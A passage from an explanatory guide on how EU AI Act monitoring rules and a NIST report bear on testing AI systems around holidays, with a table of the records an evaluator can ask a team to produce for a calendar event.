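It is unclear how much Article 72 requires in practice before December 2027. The monitoring has to show whether a system still meets requirements that include Articles 9 and 15, but neither those articles nor the rules that define most high-risk systems apply yet. The European Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

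None of the three articles mentions holidays, seasons or other calendar events. A provider could hardly argue that Christmas is unforeseeable, so if its system is riskier then, it probably has to consider that added risk under Article 9. But Article 15 doesn't explicitly require a separate accuracy figure for holidays, and a provider might report only an annual average.

The NIST report doesn't name any calendar events either. Rao and colleagues collected problems from 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, and the report sets no requirements. Several of the problems affect calendar tests. Workshop participants wanted baselines and limits that would trigger a response, and some said it was unclear what to do after finding an anomaly. The report leaves open whether monitoring should follow a regular schedule or respond to events. When dates are known in advance, a team can easily do both,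 for example by checking a sample of conversations every month and a larger one on each holiday. A company that wants calendar tests for an AI system it buys should ask for them in the contract.

### The record to ask for

To check whether a team prepared properly for a date, an evaluator should ask for a written record of that event. A general statement that the system "handles seasonality" is not enough.

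| Ask for | What to check |
|---|---|
| The event and its window | The official source, and when someone last checked it |
| The versions tested | The model, code, holiday table and time zone database match those in use on the day |
| Test results | Separate scores for the event and for ordinary days, with the number of past occurrences |
| The limit | Someone set it before the test results were available |
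| The decision | Who made it, when, and what the alternatives would have cost |
| The fallback | When the team last rehearsed it, how long the switch and the return took, and which data it shares with the main system |
| Changes during the freeze | Every exception, including retraining and updates from suppliers |
| Overrides | Size, start, end, time zone, and the forecast without the override |
| Alarms | The baseline for each day of the window, and who was on duty |
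| Outcomes | The results so far, and the date when late reports should be complete |

The record should show whether each failure came from a fixed rule, a trained model or the data that passed between them. It should also include the events that went well, because otherwise next year's team won't know how many Easters the agent has handled without failing.

The evaluator can check the record by picking one event and asking the team for the original files, because their dates are hard to dispute. If the file that sets the Easter limit is newer than the test results, the evaluator should ask what the limit was before.
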